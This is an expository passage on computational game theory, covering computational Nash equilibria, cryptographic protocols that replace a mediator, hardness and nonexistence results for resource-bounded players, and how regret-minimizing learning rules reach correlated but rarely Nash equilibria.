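"Polynomial time" means nothing in a single fixed game, so the definition uses a sequence of games $G_1,G_2,\dots$, in which codes get longer as $n$ grows. Each player chooses one efficient program for the whole sequence. Write $U_i^n$ for player $i$'s expected payoff in $G_n$. The programs form a *computational Nash equilibrium* if, for every player $i$ and every efficient program $M_i'$, there is a negligible function $\varepsilon$ such that

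$$U_i^n(M_i',M_{-i})\ \le\ U_i^n(M_i,M_{-i})+\varepsilon(n)\quad\text{for every } n.$$

The function $\varepsilon$ may depend on the deviation $M_i'$. Requiring one function for all deviations would be too strict, because for any particular length, some program contains a table of all the answers for that length. That program counts as efficient because its table has a fixed size, but the table doesn't help at longer lengths.

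*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2015) gives a condition under which an equilibrium in efficient programs exists. In the paper's example, Row seals a 0 or a 1 in an envelope, Column names a bit, and Row then opens or destroys the envelope. Row wins if it opens the envelope and the bits differ, and otherwise Column wins. In equilibrium, each player tosses a coin to choose a bit, and Row always opens the envelope.

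Players without sealed envelopes can use a commitment scheme. Row sends its bit in encrypted form and later reveals the key. Only one key decrypts the message, so Row can't change its bit after sending it. Column can't efficiently read the bit before Row reveals the key, but with unlimited computing power it could, and it would win every time.

Halpern and his co-authors proved that when the coded games represent a fixed finite game, every Nash equilibrium of that game corresponds to a computational Nash equilibrium of the coded games. Roughly, "represent" means that players can carry out each original strategy in code, and that if one player deviates efficiently, no efficient observer can distinguish the outcomes from those of some strategy in the original game. A deviation with a noticeable gain in the coded games would therefore correspond to a profitable deviation in the original game,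 which is impossible in equilibrium.

Games that use encryption in place of a sealed envelope can have additional equilibria. Suppose both players want their bits to match. Row can toss a coin and encrypt the result with a key that Column already knows, so Column can read it and always match. If the result were in a real envelope, Column could match it only half the time.

### Replacing the mediator

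In Chicken, a mediator can give each driver an expected payoff of 5, which no lottery over the Nash equilibria can match. In *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin (2000) introduced computational Nash equilibrium and asked whether two players could do without the mediator by talking first, when talking neither affects their payoffs nor commits them to anything.

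If the players have unlimited computing power, the answer is generally no. Imre Bárány proved that two such players can get only what a lottery over Nash equilibria would give them. Each driver tosses its own coins, so their choices are linked only by the conversation, which both have heard in full. A driver with unlimited computing power can use it to work out exactly how likely the other is to swerve. Their choices after the conversation are then independent best responses, which form a Nash equilibrium.

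Efficient players hear the same conversation but can't work out everything it implies. To imitate Aumann's mediator, the drivers start from a public list of three pairs: (swerve, swerve), (swerve, dare) and (dare, swerve). They then follow this protocol:

1. Row shuffles the list, encrypts every entry separately and sends the result to Column. Row proves that it has encrypted the agreed list, without revealing the order.
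2. Column picks one of the three pairs at random. It re-encrypts Row's half, so that Row can't recognise which pair it came from, and sends it back. Column proves that this half came from the list, without revealing which pair it chose.
3. Row decrypts its half, which is its recommendation. It then reveals all of *Column's* entries in their shuffled order, with the random numbers it used to encrypt them.
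4. Column checks these entries against the encrypted list and reads the one in the pair it chose.

If Column reads "swerve", it knows that it chose one of two pairs, but not whether Row's half is "swerve" or "dare". It would know exactly as much if a mediator had told it to swerve. The encryption scheme must let Column re-encrypt an entry without the key, and Dodis and colleagues point out that several existing schemes do. The exchange takes five messages. The drivers can produce a different distribution by repeating pairs on the list. For example, listing (swerve, swerve) twice gives the equilibrium in which each driver expects a payoff of 5.25.

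A driver might still cheat, and Row, who learns its recommendation first, could quit if it dislikes the recommendation. A cryptographic protocol can't prevent this, but Column can punish Row for quitting or being caught cheating by holding it to its minmax payoff. In Chicken, Column does this by daring, which leaves Row with at most 2. Row expects 4 from obeying if told to swerve and 7 if told to dare, so it has no reason to quit.

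In every two-player game, a player who obeys a recommendation in a correlated equilibrium has an expected payoff at least as high as its minmax payoff. This is because the recommended action is a best response to some distribution of the other player's actions, and the minmax payoff is the lowest that a best response can earn against any such distribution.

Dodis and colleagues proved that if secure two-party protocols exist, then for every correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, the game with talking has a computational Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs. A protocol is secure if no efficient observer can tell its results from those of a real mediator, even when one player cheats. A player therefore cannot noticeably raise its average payoff by cheating with an efficient program, because an observer could then tell the two apart by measuring that average. Nobody has proved that secure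 protocols exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ.

In Chicken the threat is credible because Column gets 7 if it dares and Row backs down. In other games the punishment can also hurt the punisher, so a player might quit and bet that the other won't carry it out. Game theorists usually rule out such empty threats by requiring equilibrium after every history. But almost no protocol would meet that requirement, because after any given message, some efficient program has the matching key written into it.

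Gradwohl and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement and a protocol that meets it. The protocol works when the correlated equilibrium is a lottery over Nash equilibria and no other such lottery is better for both players. Halpern, Pass and Seeman dropped the second condition and allowed more than two players. Neither result covers the equilibrium in which each driver gets 5, because that equilibrium is not a lottery over Nash equilibria.

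The protocol replaces the mediator's random draw, but the drivers must already have the list, and finding that list may be the hardest part in a large succinct game.

### Sharing a secret in a repeated game

Secrets can also make an equilibrium easier to find. By the *folk theorem*, threats like grim trigger can support any feasible payoffs in an infinitely repeated game that give each player more than its minmax payoff. With so many equilibria, finding one should be easy. Michael Littman and Peter Stone gave a polynomial-time algorithm for two players in 2005.

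*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is as hard as finding one of a two-player game played once, which is PPAD-hard. The proof turns any two-player game into a three-player game whose equilibria, even under repetition, correspond to those of the original.

One way to build such a game is to add an adviser. In each round the adviser picks Row or Column and suggests a different action. That player pays the adviser whatever it would have gained in the original game by following the suggestion, or receives from the adviser whatever it would have lost. There are no other payments.

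Row and Column can each always avoid an expected loss by playing a best response to the other's current strategy, and the adviser can avoid one by suggesting a best response. The payments add up to zero, so in equilibrium everyone's expected payoff is 0. If first-round play were not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the adviser could profit in that round and lose nothing afterwards. In any equilibrium, first-round play is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

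Column and the adviser cannot threaten Row with a payoff below 0 in this game if they randomise independently, but they can if they share secret coin tosses. Suppose the original game is matching pennies, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, and Row wins when the coins match. Column uses the shared toss to choose its side, and the adviser suggests the same side to Row. Row fails to match half the time and gets −1 in this game each time, so it averages −0.5.

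Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, use this kind of punishment to make equilibria easy to find. Their programs differ from those of Borgs and colleagues in two ways. They can remember secrets from earlier rounds, and only efficient deviations count. Play has three phases:

1. Everyone follows a fixed public schedule of actions. Its frequencies approximate a correlated equilibrium, which the algorithm finds by linear programming.
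2. If someone deviates, the others agree on a secret without any private channel. They use their actions in the game as 0s and 1s to broadcast public encryption keys. One of them then picks a random seed and broadcasts it in encrypted form, once for each of the other punishers.
3. The punishers feed the seed and the round number into a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient program can tell from random numbers. They all get the same numbers, and use them to choose a joint punishment in every round from then on.

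The deviator sees every action but can't decrypt the seed, so it does only negligibly better than it would against truly random punishment. The algorithm computes the strategies in polynomial time for any fixed number of players, and they form an ε-equilibrium with ε as small as one over any chosen power of the game's size. It also works for large numbers of players if each player's payoff depends on only a few others. The theorem assumes that secure public-key encryption exists.

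The players must also be extremely patient, because the deviator can profit while the others exchange keys. With three players and 2,000-bit keys and messages, the exchange takes about 4,000 rounds. If the deviator can earn 1 extra in each round, the discount factor must be about 0.9999975 to keep its total gain below 0.01. At that discount factor, a payoff 400,000 rounds away counts for 37% of an immediate one.

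Punishing forever may also hurt the punishers, so Halpern and his co-authors also give a version in which punishment lasts a limited time and play then returns to the schedule. In this version, no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating after any history, whatever is in the players' memories. The punishers use new keys each time, so a deviator who holds one key can't profit from it for long.

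Both theorems are correct. A deviator with unlimited time could decrypt the seed and predict every punishment, and the hardness result still holds against such deviators. But anyone who wants equilibria to be easy to compute because the players are limited should also limit the deviations, so I think the second model is more consistent. That model does not show that ordinary groups find such equilibria, since few would spend thousands of rounds exchanging encryption keys through their moves.

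Limiting players to efficient programs can create equilibria by ruling out profitable deviations, but it can also remove equilibria by ruling out the strategies they require. Chen and Tang (2015), in *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, proved that both happen in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some pairs of strategies are in equilibrium only among polynomial-time programs, and others only among programs with no time limit.

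### A zero-sum game with no equilibrium

Some games have no equilibrium when every strategy must be an efficient program. If two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, there is no equilibrium, because it is always better to name a larger one. Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2018), in *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, reproduce this in a game with short moves and easily computed payoffs by making players compete in running time.

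In the $n$th game, both players receive the same $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ puzzles. To make puzzle $i$, chance draws a random string of $i\log_2 n$ bits and applies a one-way function $f$ to it. A player solves the puzzle by finding any string that $f$ maps to the same value. Each player's payoff is the number of puzzles it solves minus the number its opponent solves.

For $n=1{,}000$ there are ten puzzles, with strings of 10, 20 and so on up to 100 bits. Trying every string takes about a thousand tests for the first puzzle, a million for the second and $10^{30}$ for the last. Puzzle $i$ takes about $n^i$ tests, so a program that solves one more puzzle does about $n$ times as much work and still runs in polynomial time.

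Now suppose that two programs are in equilibrium and that both run in at most $n^r$ steps. Puzzle $i$ hides $k=i\log_2 n$ bits, so

$$n^r=2^{r\log_2 n}=2^{rk/i}.$$

From puzzle $60r$ onwards, this is at most $2^{k/60}$ steps. If $f$ is strong enough, that is too few for a real chance of success, so each player almost certainly solves at most $60r$ puzzles. But Row could switch to a program that solves the first $60r+1$ by trying every string, which takes about $n^{60r+2}$ steps. This program also runs in polynomial time and raises Row's payoff by nearly 1, so the original two programs were not in equilibrium.

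A gain of nearly 1 is not negligible, and Row can gain any larger amount by solving more puzzles, so the theorem rules out ε-equilibria for every fixed ε. If the players had no time limit, both solving every puzzle would be an equilibrium. *On the Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2019), the later version of the paper, shows that every such sequence of games has an ε-equilibrium if players may use arbitrary Turing machines.

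The race continues only because the puzzles get harder so gradually that more running time always solves another one. If each game instead had a single puzzle with $n$ hidden bits, no efficient program could solve it with more than negligible probability, and both players answering at random would be an equilibrium.

Halpern and colleagues compare this with Bitcoin, where the puzzles that miners solve for money get harder as their computers get faster. But miners have to pay for electricity. If computation reduces a player's payoff, as in the machine games of Halpern and Pass, players stop when solving the next puzzle would lose them more than they would gain.

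The proof also applies only to enormous games. Even if both programs run in $n$ steps, the proof needs 61 puzzles, so $n$ must be more than $2^{60}$. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take over 36 years to run $n$ steps, and Row's better program would need more than $2^{3{,}700}$ steps. The theorem shows that no efficient program is best, but it does not show that real competitors will keep switching programs.

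### How strong must the one-way function be?

An ordinary one-way function only has to be hard for polynomial-time programs to invert. The theorem requires a function $f$ that is much harder to invert. For all sufficiently large $k$, any program that runs for at most $2^{k/30}$ steps must have less than a $2^{-k/10}$ chance of inverting $f$ on a random $k$-bit string. For $k=3{,}000$, that means a chance below $2^{-300}$ after $2^{100}$ steps.

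This assumes that inverting $f$ is exponentially hard, an assumption that the 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not necessarily undermine. We can write the problem of inverting $f$ as a 3-SAT formula with a variable for each gate of the circuit that computes $f$. But the running time of the new 3-SAT algorithm depends on the number of variables, which may be far larger than $k$.

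If the circuit has a fixed number of gates per input bit, the algorithm needs fewer than $2^{k/30}$ steps once the strings are long enough. So the refutation rules out functions of the required strength with circuits that small. But with ten gates per bit, and the hidden constant in the algorithm's running time set to 1, the strings must have about $2^{60{,}000{,}000}$ bits before the algorithm is that fast.

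If the circuit has $k^2$ gates, the bound on the algorithm's running time is far above $2^k$, roughly the time needed to try every string. The theorem allows any function computable in polynomial time, so the refutation does not disprove the theorem's assumption, which remains unproved. The protocols for replacing a mediator and sharing a seed are even less affected, since they only need to resist polynomial-time attacks.

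### A fixed limit on steps

The puzzle game depends on the fact that there is no largest polynomial. Halpern, Pass and Reichman's second example has no equilibrium even though every program has the same limit of $T$ steps. Alice and Bob first play matching pennies. Each then uses their remaining steps to print as many characters as possible, and whoever prints more wins a bonus of 1 from the other. Printing a character and generating a random bit each take one step.

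Let $T=100$. A player who always shows the same side uses one step to print it and has 99 left. A player who tosses a coin has at most 98 left.

If neither player randomises, the loser at matching pennies can win by showing the other side. If both toss a coin and print 98 characters, Alice can drop the toss, show whichever side does at least as well against Bob, and print 99 characters to win the bonus. If only Alice tosses a coin and Bob prints 99 characters, Bob wins the bonus, but Alice can drop her toss and print 99 characters too, which denies him the bonus. Halpern and his co-authors show that one player can always improve, and that the game has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

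Halpern and Pass's game of rock-paper-scissors with a small penalty for randomising still had an approximate equilibrium, because players gained so little by avoiding the penalty. Here, saving a single step determines whether a player gets a bonus of 1. The example also shows that a penalty for randomising can leave a game without the equilibrium that Nash's theorem would otherwise guarantee, even when there are only finitely many programs.

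### Unequal computing power

In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) ask how equilibrium depends on the players' *relative* computing power. They start from Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey's no-trade theorem, under which rational traders with a common prior do not trade merely because they have different private information. They ask whether limits on computation could make AI agents trade anyway.

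In one model, a player with power τ chooses a list of τ actions in advance and repeats it forever. The player may play something else first, but that doesn't affect its long-run average payoff. The players are in equilibrium if the most that either could gain by choosing another list shrinks to zero as both players' power grows without limit.

Suppose Row and Column play matching pennies again, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Row repeats a list of 100 actions, half of them heads, and Column repeats a list of 101, with 50 heads and 51 tails. Since 100 and 101 have no common factor, every action on Row's list meets every action on Column's exactly once in 10,100 rounds. Row therefore gets the same average as it would against a coin with a slight bias towards tails, and its best list is all tails. Switching to that list raises Row's average from 0.5 to 51/101, a gain of about 0.005.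 The gain shrinks towards zero as the lists get longer.

If both lists have 100 actions, the players repeat the same pairs of actions in every cycle. One of the players averages at most 0.5, and it could win every round by choosing the action that beats each one on the other's list. This would raise its average by at least 0.5, however long the lists are.

Li and Deng prove that players whose relative difference in computing power shrinks to zero can reach equilibrium in every two-player game if and only if, from some point on, their powers are never equal. They conclude that identical AI systems may fail to reach equilibrium where slightly different ones would.

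But Li and Deng's more general theorem requires the greatest common divisor of the two lengths to become small compared with the lengths, so unequal power is not what produces the stability. If one list has 1,000 actions and the other 2,000, the player with the longer list can answer every action on the shorter one, and matching pennies is again unstable. Adding one action to the longer list makes the game nearly stable. It is hard to see why a slightly larger computer would have this effect outside the model.

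The stability also depends on forcing players to use all their power. If they may choose shorter lists, the player with the longer list in matching pennies can switch to one as long as its opponent's and win every round. If that player was averaging less than 2/3, switching gains it more than 1/3. If it was averaging at least 2/3, its opponent was averaging at most 1/3 and can gain at least 1/3 by reversing every action on its own list. Li and Deng show that there is no equilibrium at any levels of power when players may choose shorter lists.

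The players in this model also can't react to each other or randomise. If they could toss true coins, matching pennies would have its usual equilibrium. Li and Deng argue that AI agents use pseudorandom numbers from a fixed seed, so their actions eventually repeat. But their test for equilibrium lets a deviating player choose the best reply to the opponent's exact sequence, as if it knew the seed. If each player draws its seed at random and keeps it secret, an efficient opponent can gain at most a negligible amount by trying to predict the sequence.

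Li and Deng interpret the lack of an equilibrium as trade, because the agents keep adjusting their strategies. But Milgrom and Stokey's theorem is about exchanges that both sides accept, and in matching pennies every adjustment that helps one player hurts the other.

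## Can players learn their way to an equilibrium they cannot compute?

Li and Deng's agents choose their lists of actions in advance, so they never learn from what the other side does. People who play the same game repeatedly usually adjust to each other's play. If simple adjustments bring them to an equilibrium, nobody has to compute it, which is the resting-point defence again. Theorists have proved that such adjustments lead to correlated equilibrium and have bounded how long they take, but for Nash equilibrium they have mostly proved limits on what learning can do.

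### Regret and the record of play

Suppose the same players play one game for $T$ rounds, and write $s^t$ for the action profile in round $t$. Player $i$'s *external regret* is how much more it would have earned from the best single action, if everyone else had acted as they did:

$$\max_{k}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_i(k,s^t_{-i})-u_i(s^t)\bigr].$$

*Swap regret* lets the replacement depend on the action it replaces, as in "whenever you took the highway, you should have taken the back road". If $\varphi$ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action, swap regret is

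$$\max_{\varphi}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_i(\varphi(s_i^t),s^t_{-i})-u_i(s^t)\bigr].$$

Suppose play alternates between (A, left) and (C, right), the two profiles in the earlier three-action example. No fixed action would have done better, so the player has no external regret. But the player would have gained 2 every other round by playing B instead of C, so its average swap regret is 1.

The link to correlated equilibrium takes one line. Let $z(s)$ be the fraction of the $T$ rounds in which the players chose profile $s$. Grouping the rounds by profile gives

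$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_i(\varphi(s_i^t),s^t_{-i})-u_i(s^t)\bigr]=\sum_s z(s)\bigl[u_i(\varphi(s_i),s_{-i})-u_i(s)\bigr].$$

The right side is what player $i$ would gain from the deviation $\varphi$ if a mediator drew recommendations from $z$. So if every player's average swap regret is at most ε, the record $z$ is an ε-correlated equilibrium. If those averages shrink to zero, the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria. The same argument with fixed replacements shows that low external regret leads to coarse correlated equilibria.

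The record need not settle on any one equilibrium, since it can get ever closer to the set while wandering along it.

### Regret matching in Chicken

*A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) gives a rule simple enough to follow by hand. If a player's last action was $j$, it calculates, for each alternative $k$, how much more it would have earned on average over all rounds so far if it had played $k$ every time it played $j$. It switches to $k$ only if this gain is positive, with probability equal to the gain divided by a fixed number. The fixed number must be large enough to leave some chance of repeating $j$, and in Chicken any number above 2 is large enough.

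Let that number be 3, and suppose both drivers start by swerving. One possible run is:

| Round | Row | Column | Row's chance of switching next | Column's chance of switching next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swerve | Swerve | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | Dare | Dare | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | Swerve | Dare | 0 | 1/9 |
| 4 | Swerve | Dare | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, each driver would have gained 1 by daring, so each switches with probability 1/3. Both happen to switch, and they crash in round 2. Each would have gained 2 by swerving in that round, an average of 1 over the two rounds, so each again switches with probability 1/3. This time only Row switches.

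After round 3, Row compares swerving with daring in the rounds where it swerved. Daring would have gained it 1 in round 1 and lost it 2 in round 3, so Row has no reason to switch. Column would have gained 2 by swerving in round 2 and lost 1 by swerving in round 3. Its average gain over the three rounds would have been 1/3, so it switches with probability 1/9. Column happens not to switch, and by the end of round 4 its regret is also gone. Further rounds only make switching look worse, so the drivers stay in this pure equilibrium forever. With different random choices, they could have ended up in the other one.

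Hart and Mas-Colell proved that in any finite game, if every player follows this rule, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. Each player must know its own payoffs and see what the others do, but it needn't know their payoffs. A player with ten actions keeps ninety running totals.

The drivers can't use the rule to reach the correlated equilibrium that gives each of them a payoff of 5. A driver in that equilibrium strictly prefers to obey, so if the record came close enough to it, neither driver would have any regret or switch. They would repeat their last profile, which would move the record away from the equilibrium. More generally, Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the record either converges to a pure Nash equilibrium or leaves the set of correlated equilibria infinitely often. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so there the record leaves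 the set infinitely often.

### Protection against any opponent

Regret matching's guarantee holds only when every player uses it. Hart and Mas-Colell also analyse a variant that eliminates a player's own regret whatever the others do. It treats the player's regrets as rates of switching between actions, and plays each action with the probability at which switches into it balance switches out of it. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithm balances switches in the same way.

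Suppose daring instead of swerving would have gained Row a total of 1 so far, and swerving instead of daring a total of 3. The balanced proportions then have Row swerve with probability 3/4. If Column now swerves, the first total rises by 1 with probability 3/4, and the second falls by 1 with probability 1/4. Weighting these changes by the current totals gives an expected change of

$$\tfrac34\times1\times1-\tfrac14\times3\times1=0.$$

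If Column dares, the changes are twice as large and in the opposite direction, so they also cancel.

The two totals, with negative totals counted as zero, are the coordinates of a point. On average, each round's step is at right angles to the line from the origin to the point, so by Pythagoras the squared distance from the origin grows by at most the squared length of the step. In Chicken, that is at most 4. After $T$ rounds the distance is typically at most $2\sqrt T$, so neither regret is much more than $2/\sqrt T$ per round, which is 0.02 after 10,000 rounds.

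### Best responses to calibrated forecasts

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found an earlier route to correlated equilibrium in 1997. Their players forecast what the others will do and play a best response to the forecast. The forecasts only have to be *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage.

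This is enough because Row swerved only when the forecast made swerving a best response. Row's forecasts differed across those rounds, but calibration means that Column's actual play in them averages out to a mixture of those forecasts. An action that is best against each of several forecasts is also best against any mixture of them, so Row can't regret having swerved. The same holds for daring, and for Column.

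For example, in the equilibrium that gives each driver a payoff of 5, Row could forecast in two thirds of the rounds that Column has a 50% chance of swerving, and in the rest that Column is certain to swerve. Row would swerve after the first forecast and dare after the second.

No deterministic forecasting method is calibrated against every opponent. An opponent who can work out the forecast could swerve whenever the forecast chance of swerving is below one half and dare otherwise. The forecaster therefore has to randomise, and can achieve calibration by keeping its swap regret low. Peng and Rubinstein (2023) explain the connection in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*: if it rains on 50% of the days with a 30% forecast, the forecaster regrets not having replaced 30% with 50%.

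Forecasting takes more work than regret matching. To forecast an opponent with ten actions, even using only multiples of 10%, a player must track 92,378 possible forecasts, compared with ninety totals for regret matching.

### How many rounds?

For the rest of this comparison, payoffs run from 0 to 1. External regret falls quickly. *Multiplicative weights*, the standard method, applies the logit rule to past payoffs, choosing each action with a probability that grows exponentially in the total payoff the action would have earned so far. With $N$ actions, its average external regret after $T$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$, so about $4(\ln N)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to bring it down to ε.

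*From External to Internal Regret* (Blum and Mansour, 2007) shows how to turn any method with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The player runs one copy of the method for each action, and each copy looks for the best replacement for its action. The player then solves linear equations to find probabilities for the actions that stay the same after the copies' replacements are made. The player's swap regret is the sum of the copies' external regrets, and it can be brought down to ε in roughly $(N\ln N)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

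Peng and Rubinstein (2023) and, independently, *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) removed the factor of $N$ when ε is fixed. Their methods also run several copies, but at different speeds. With three copies and a million rounds, one copy could change its strategy every 10,000 rounds, the second every 100 and the third every round. In each round the player picks one copy at random and follows it.

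Number the copies from 1, the slowest, to $d$, the fastest. Each copy except the slowest starts afresh whenever the next slower one changes its strategy. Let $P_i$ be copy $i$'s average payoff. Let $B_i$ be the average payoff from playing the best single action in each stretch between copy $i$'s restarts, and let $B_{d+1}$ be the average from playing the best action in every single round. Low external regret means that $P_i$ is at least $B_i-\delta$ for some small δ. While copy $i$ keeps its strategy fixed, no swap can earn more than the best single action for that period, so swapping gains it at most $B_{i+1}-P_i$, which is at most $B_{i+1}-B_i+\delta$. When we average these gains over the copies, every $B$ cancels except the first and the last, so the player's average swap regret is at most

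$$\delta+\frac{B_{d+1}-B_1}{d}\ \le\ \delta+\frac1d.$$

This bound doesn't depend on the number of actions. But each additional copy multiplies the number of rounds, and a small error requires many copies. Peng and Rubinstein give an explicit count of $(16\ln N/\varepsilon^2)^{2/\varepsilon}$ rounds. The table compares the three formulas, with the constant in Blum and Mansour's formula set to 1.

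| Actions | ε | Low external regret | Low swap regret, Blum and Mansour | Low swap regret, Peng and Rubinstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 111 | 28,000 | $4\times10^{10}$ |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2,763 | 690,000 | $10^{81}$ |
| 138 billion | 0.5 | 410 | $1.4\times10^{13}$ | $7\times10^{12}$ |
| $2^{1000}$ | 0.1 | 280,000 | $10^{306}$ | $10^{121}$ |

Dagan and colleagues note that the newer methods need fewer rounds only when ε is well above $\ln\ln N/\ln N$. That ratio is 0.28 for a thousand actions and 0.13 for the 138 billion routes across the street grid. For ε = 0.1, the formulas for the older and newer methods give the same number of rounds at around $10^{108}$ actions. A player has that many plans in a game tree with about 360 yes-or-no decisions, so the result matters mainly for the theory of such trees. The earlier polynomial-time guarantee for any constant error came from this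 result.

The faster count also measures regret over the probabilities that players choose, not the actions they draw from them. If a player draws from 1,000 actions for only 1,000 rounds, it uses most of them no more than twice. In hindsight, it could replace each action with whichever one happened to do best in the rounds when it was played. Players who must commit to a single action each round need a number of rounds at least roughly proportional to $N$.

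Both 2023 papers prove that, for any method, if the number of rounds is much smaller than the number of actions, it must grow exponentially in some power of 1/ε. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that players who choose points in a $d$-dimensional region can need a number of rounds exponential in $d$ to get average swap regret down to one over some fixed power of $d$.

These bounds hold even against opponents who try to cause regret. If all the players use the same suitable method, their play is more predictable and regret falls faster. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) cites a method whose average swap regret for $n$ players is at most about $nN^{5/2}(\ln T)/T$. Halving the error takes about twice as many rounds with this method, instead of four times as many. But with two players and 1,000 actions, this bound requires fewer rounds than Blum and Mansour's only when ε is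 below about 0.000003, ignoring constants.

For a commuter who chooses among 1,000 routes once a day, 690,000 rounds is about 1,900 years. Low external regret would take under eight years. Regret may fall much sooner than these bounds guarantee.

### Where learning reaches a Nash equilibrium

In two-player zero-sum games, if both players have low external regret, their average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. Suppose Row's average payoff over all rounds is $v$, and each player's average external regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Then no action would have earned Row more than $v+\varepsilon$ against Column's average strategy, and no action by Column would have held Row's average strategy to a payoff below $v-\varepsilon$. If both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating.

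Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, describe a similar result for traffic. If there are so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on the others, and they all keep their external regret low, the traffic approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium.

Other games are harder because each player's equilibrium strategy depends on payoffs the player doesn't know. A learning rule is *uncoupled* if a player's adjustments depend only on its own payoffs and what it observes. Regret matching is uncoupled. In 2003 Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game if it is deterministic, runs in continuous time and depends only on the current strategies. This is true even if the rule only has to work in games with a single equilibrium.

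In matching pennies, Row is indifferent between all its strategies when Column shows heads half the time. For any mixed strategy Row might be using, there are payoffs for Column that would make it part of the game's only equilibrium. Row must keep its strategy in that game and, because it doesn't know Column's payoffs, must also keep it in games where it isn't an equilibrium strategy. Near the equilibrium, therefore, how fast each player's strategy changes depends to a first approximation only on how far the *other* player is from equilibrium. A player's distance from its own equilibrium strategy does not itself move the player back, so play in matching pennies can keep circling. With three players who each respond to the next one in a ring, some small disturbance always grows, except in borderline cases that the theorem's assumptions exclude.

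Memory and randomness help players reach equilibrium, according to the survey of later work in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026). In games that have a pure equilibrium, players can find one if they remember two rounds, but remembering only one is sometimes not enough. Rules that experiment at random can bring play close to equilibrium in every finite game, and some do so even when players never see each other's actions.

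Such rules work by searching. In one of them, a player repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and its action was a best response, and otherwise chooses at random. If fifty players with two actions each have only one pure equilibrium, they must play it by chance twice in a row before they settle on it, which could take about $10^{30}$ rounds.

### How much the players must tell each other

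Faster rules can't avoid this problem entirely. Players who know only their own payoffs can learn about the others' only through play, and each round conveys a limited amount of information. Babichenko and Rubinstein used this limit in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) to prove that, for some constant ε, the number of rounds any uncoupled rule needs to reach an ε-equilibrium in the worst case is exponential in the number of players, even if each player has only two actions. For two players, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as some fixed power of $N$.

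Peng and Rubinstein cite a later result that two players with $N$ actions each must exchange nearly $N^2$ bits to find an approximate Nash equilibrium, hardly fewer than it takes to send a whole payoff table. With 1,000 actions, that is about a million bits. It takes about ten bits to specify an action, so the players exchange about 20 bits per round and need roughly 50,000 rounds, ignoring constants. For an approximate correlated equilibrium with a fixed ε, the number of bits grows only as a power of $\log N$.

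The limit has nothing to do with computing power. Players who could solve any PPAD problem instantly would still need all those rounds.

### Rules that may use the whole game

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that even learning rules that depend on everyone's payoffs can't always lead players to equilibrium. They found a two-player game with three actions each for which no continuous rule, however hard to compute, brings play to the equilibria from every starting point in a way that withstands arbitrarily small errors. This is because the game's equilibria form a closed loop, while the set of all strategy pairs is a solid region without holes, and no continuous motion can shrink such a region onto a loop.

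The game is *degenerate*, meaning that it has exact ties between payoffs that almost any small change would break. For games without such ties, the preprint *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) shows that a convergent rule exists. But Milionis and colleagues also proved that, for small enough ε, there are games, including some without ties, in which no rule converges to the set of ε-equilibria. A randomly chosen game has a nonzero chance of being one of them.

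*Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) examines the convergent rules for non-degenerate games. The simplest moves everyone straight towards one chosen equilibrium, slowing to a stop if another equilibrium is in the way. In Chicken, the chosen equilibrium might be the one where Row dares and Column swerves. This is hardly learning, since whoever designs the rule has to find the equilibrium first.

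Biggar and his co-authors conjecture that this is unavoidable. If a rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every non-degenerate game, and a fast program can compute each step, then P = PPAD, meaning that every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. Jain's argument about the laptop assumes that the whole process is quick. The conjecture requires only that each step be quick, and the number of steps could be enormous. They prove that similarly unlikely consequences follow for three families of rules:

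- If the rule heads straight for one equilibrium, then P = PPAD. A single step reveals a line that contains an equilibrium, and a fast algorithm can find any equilibrium on a given line.
- A second kind of rule divides the strategies into slices with one equilibrium each, and bends its paths near the boundaries to keep the motion continuous. If such a rule were efficient, then NP = RP, so randomised polynomial-time programs could solve every problem in NP. The line from a random point almost surely contains an equilibrium only if the game has just one, and deciding whether it has just one is NP-hard.
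- If the rule comes with an efficiently computable measure of progress that improves at every step until equilibrium, then PPAD = CLS. CLS contains the PPAD problems that a program can also solve by repeatedly making local improvements, though possibly very many of them. Most theorists think it is smaller than PPAD.

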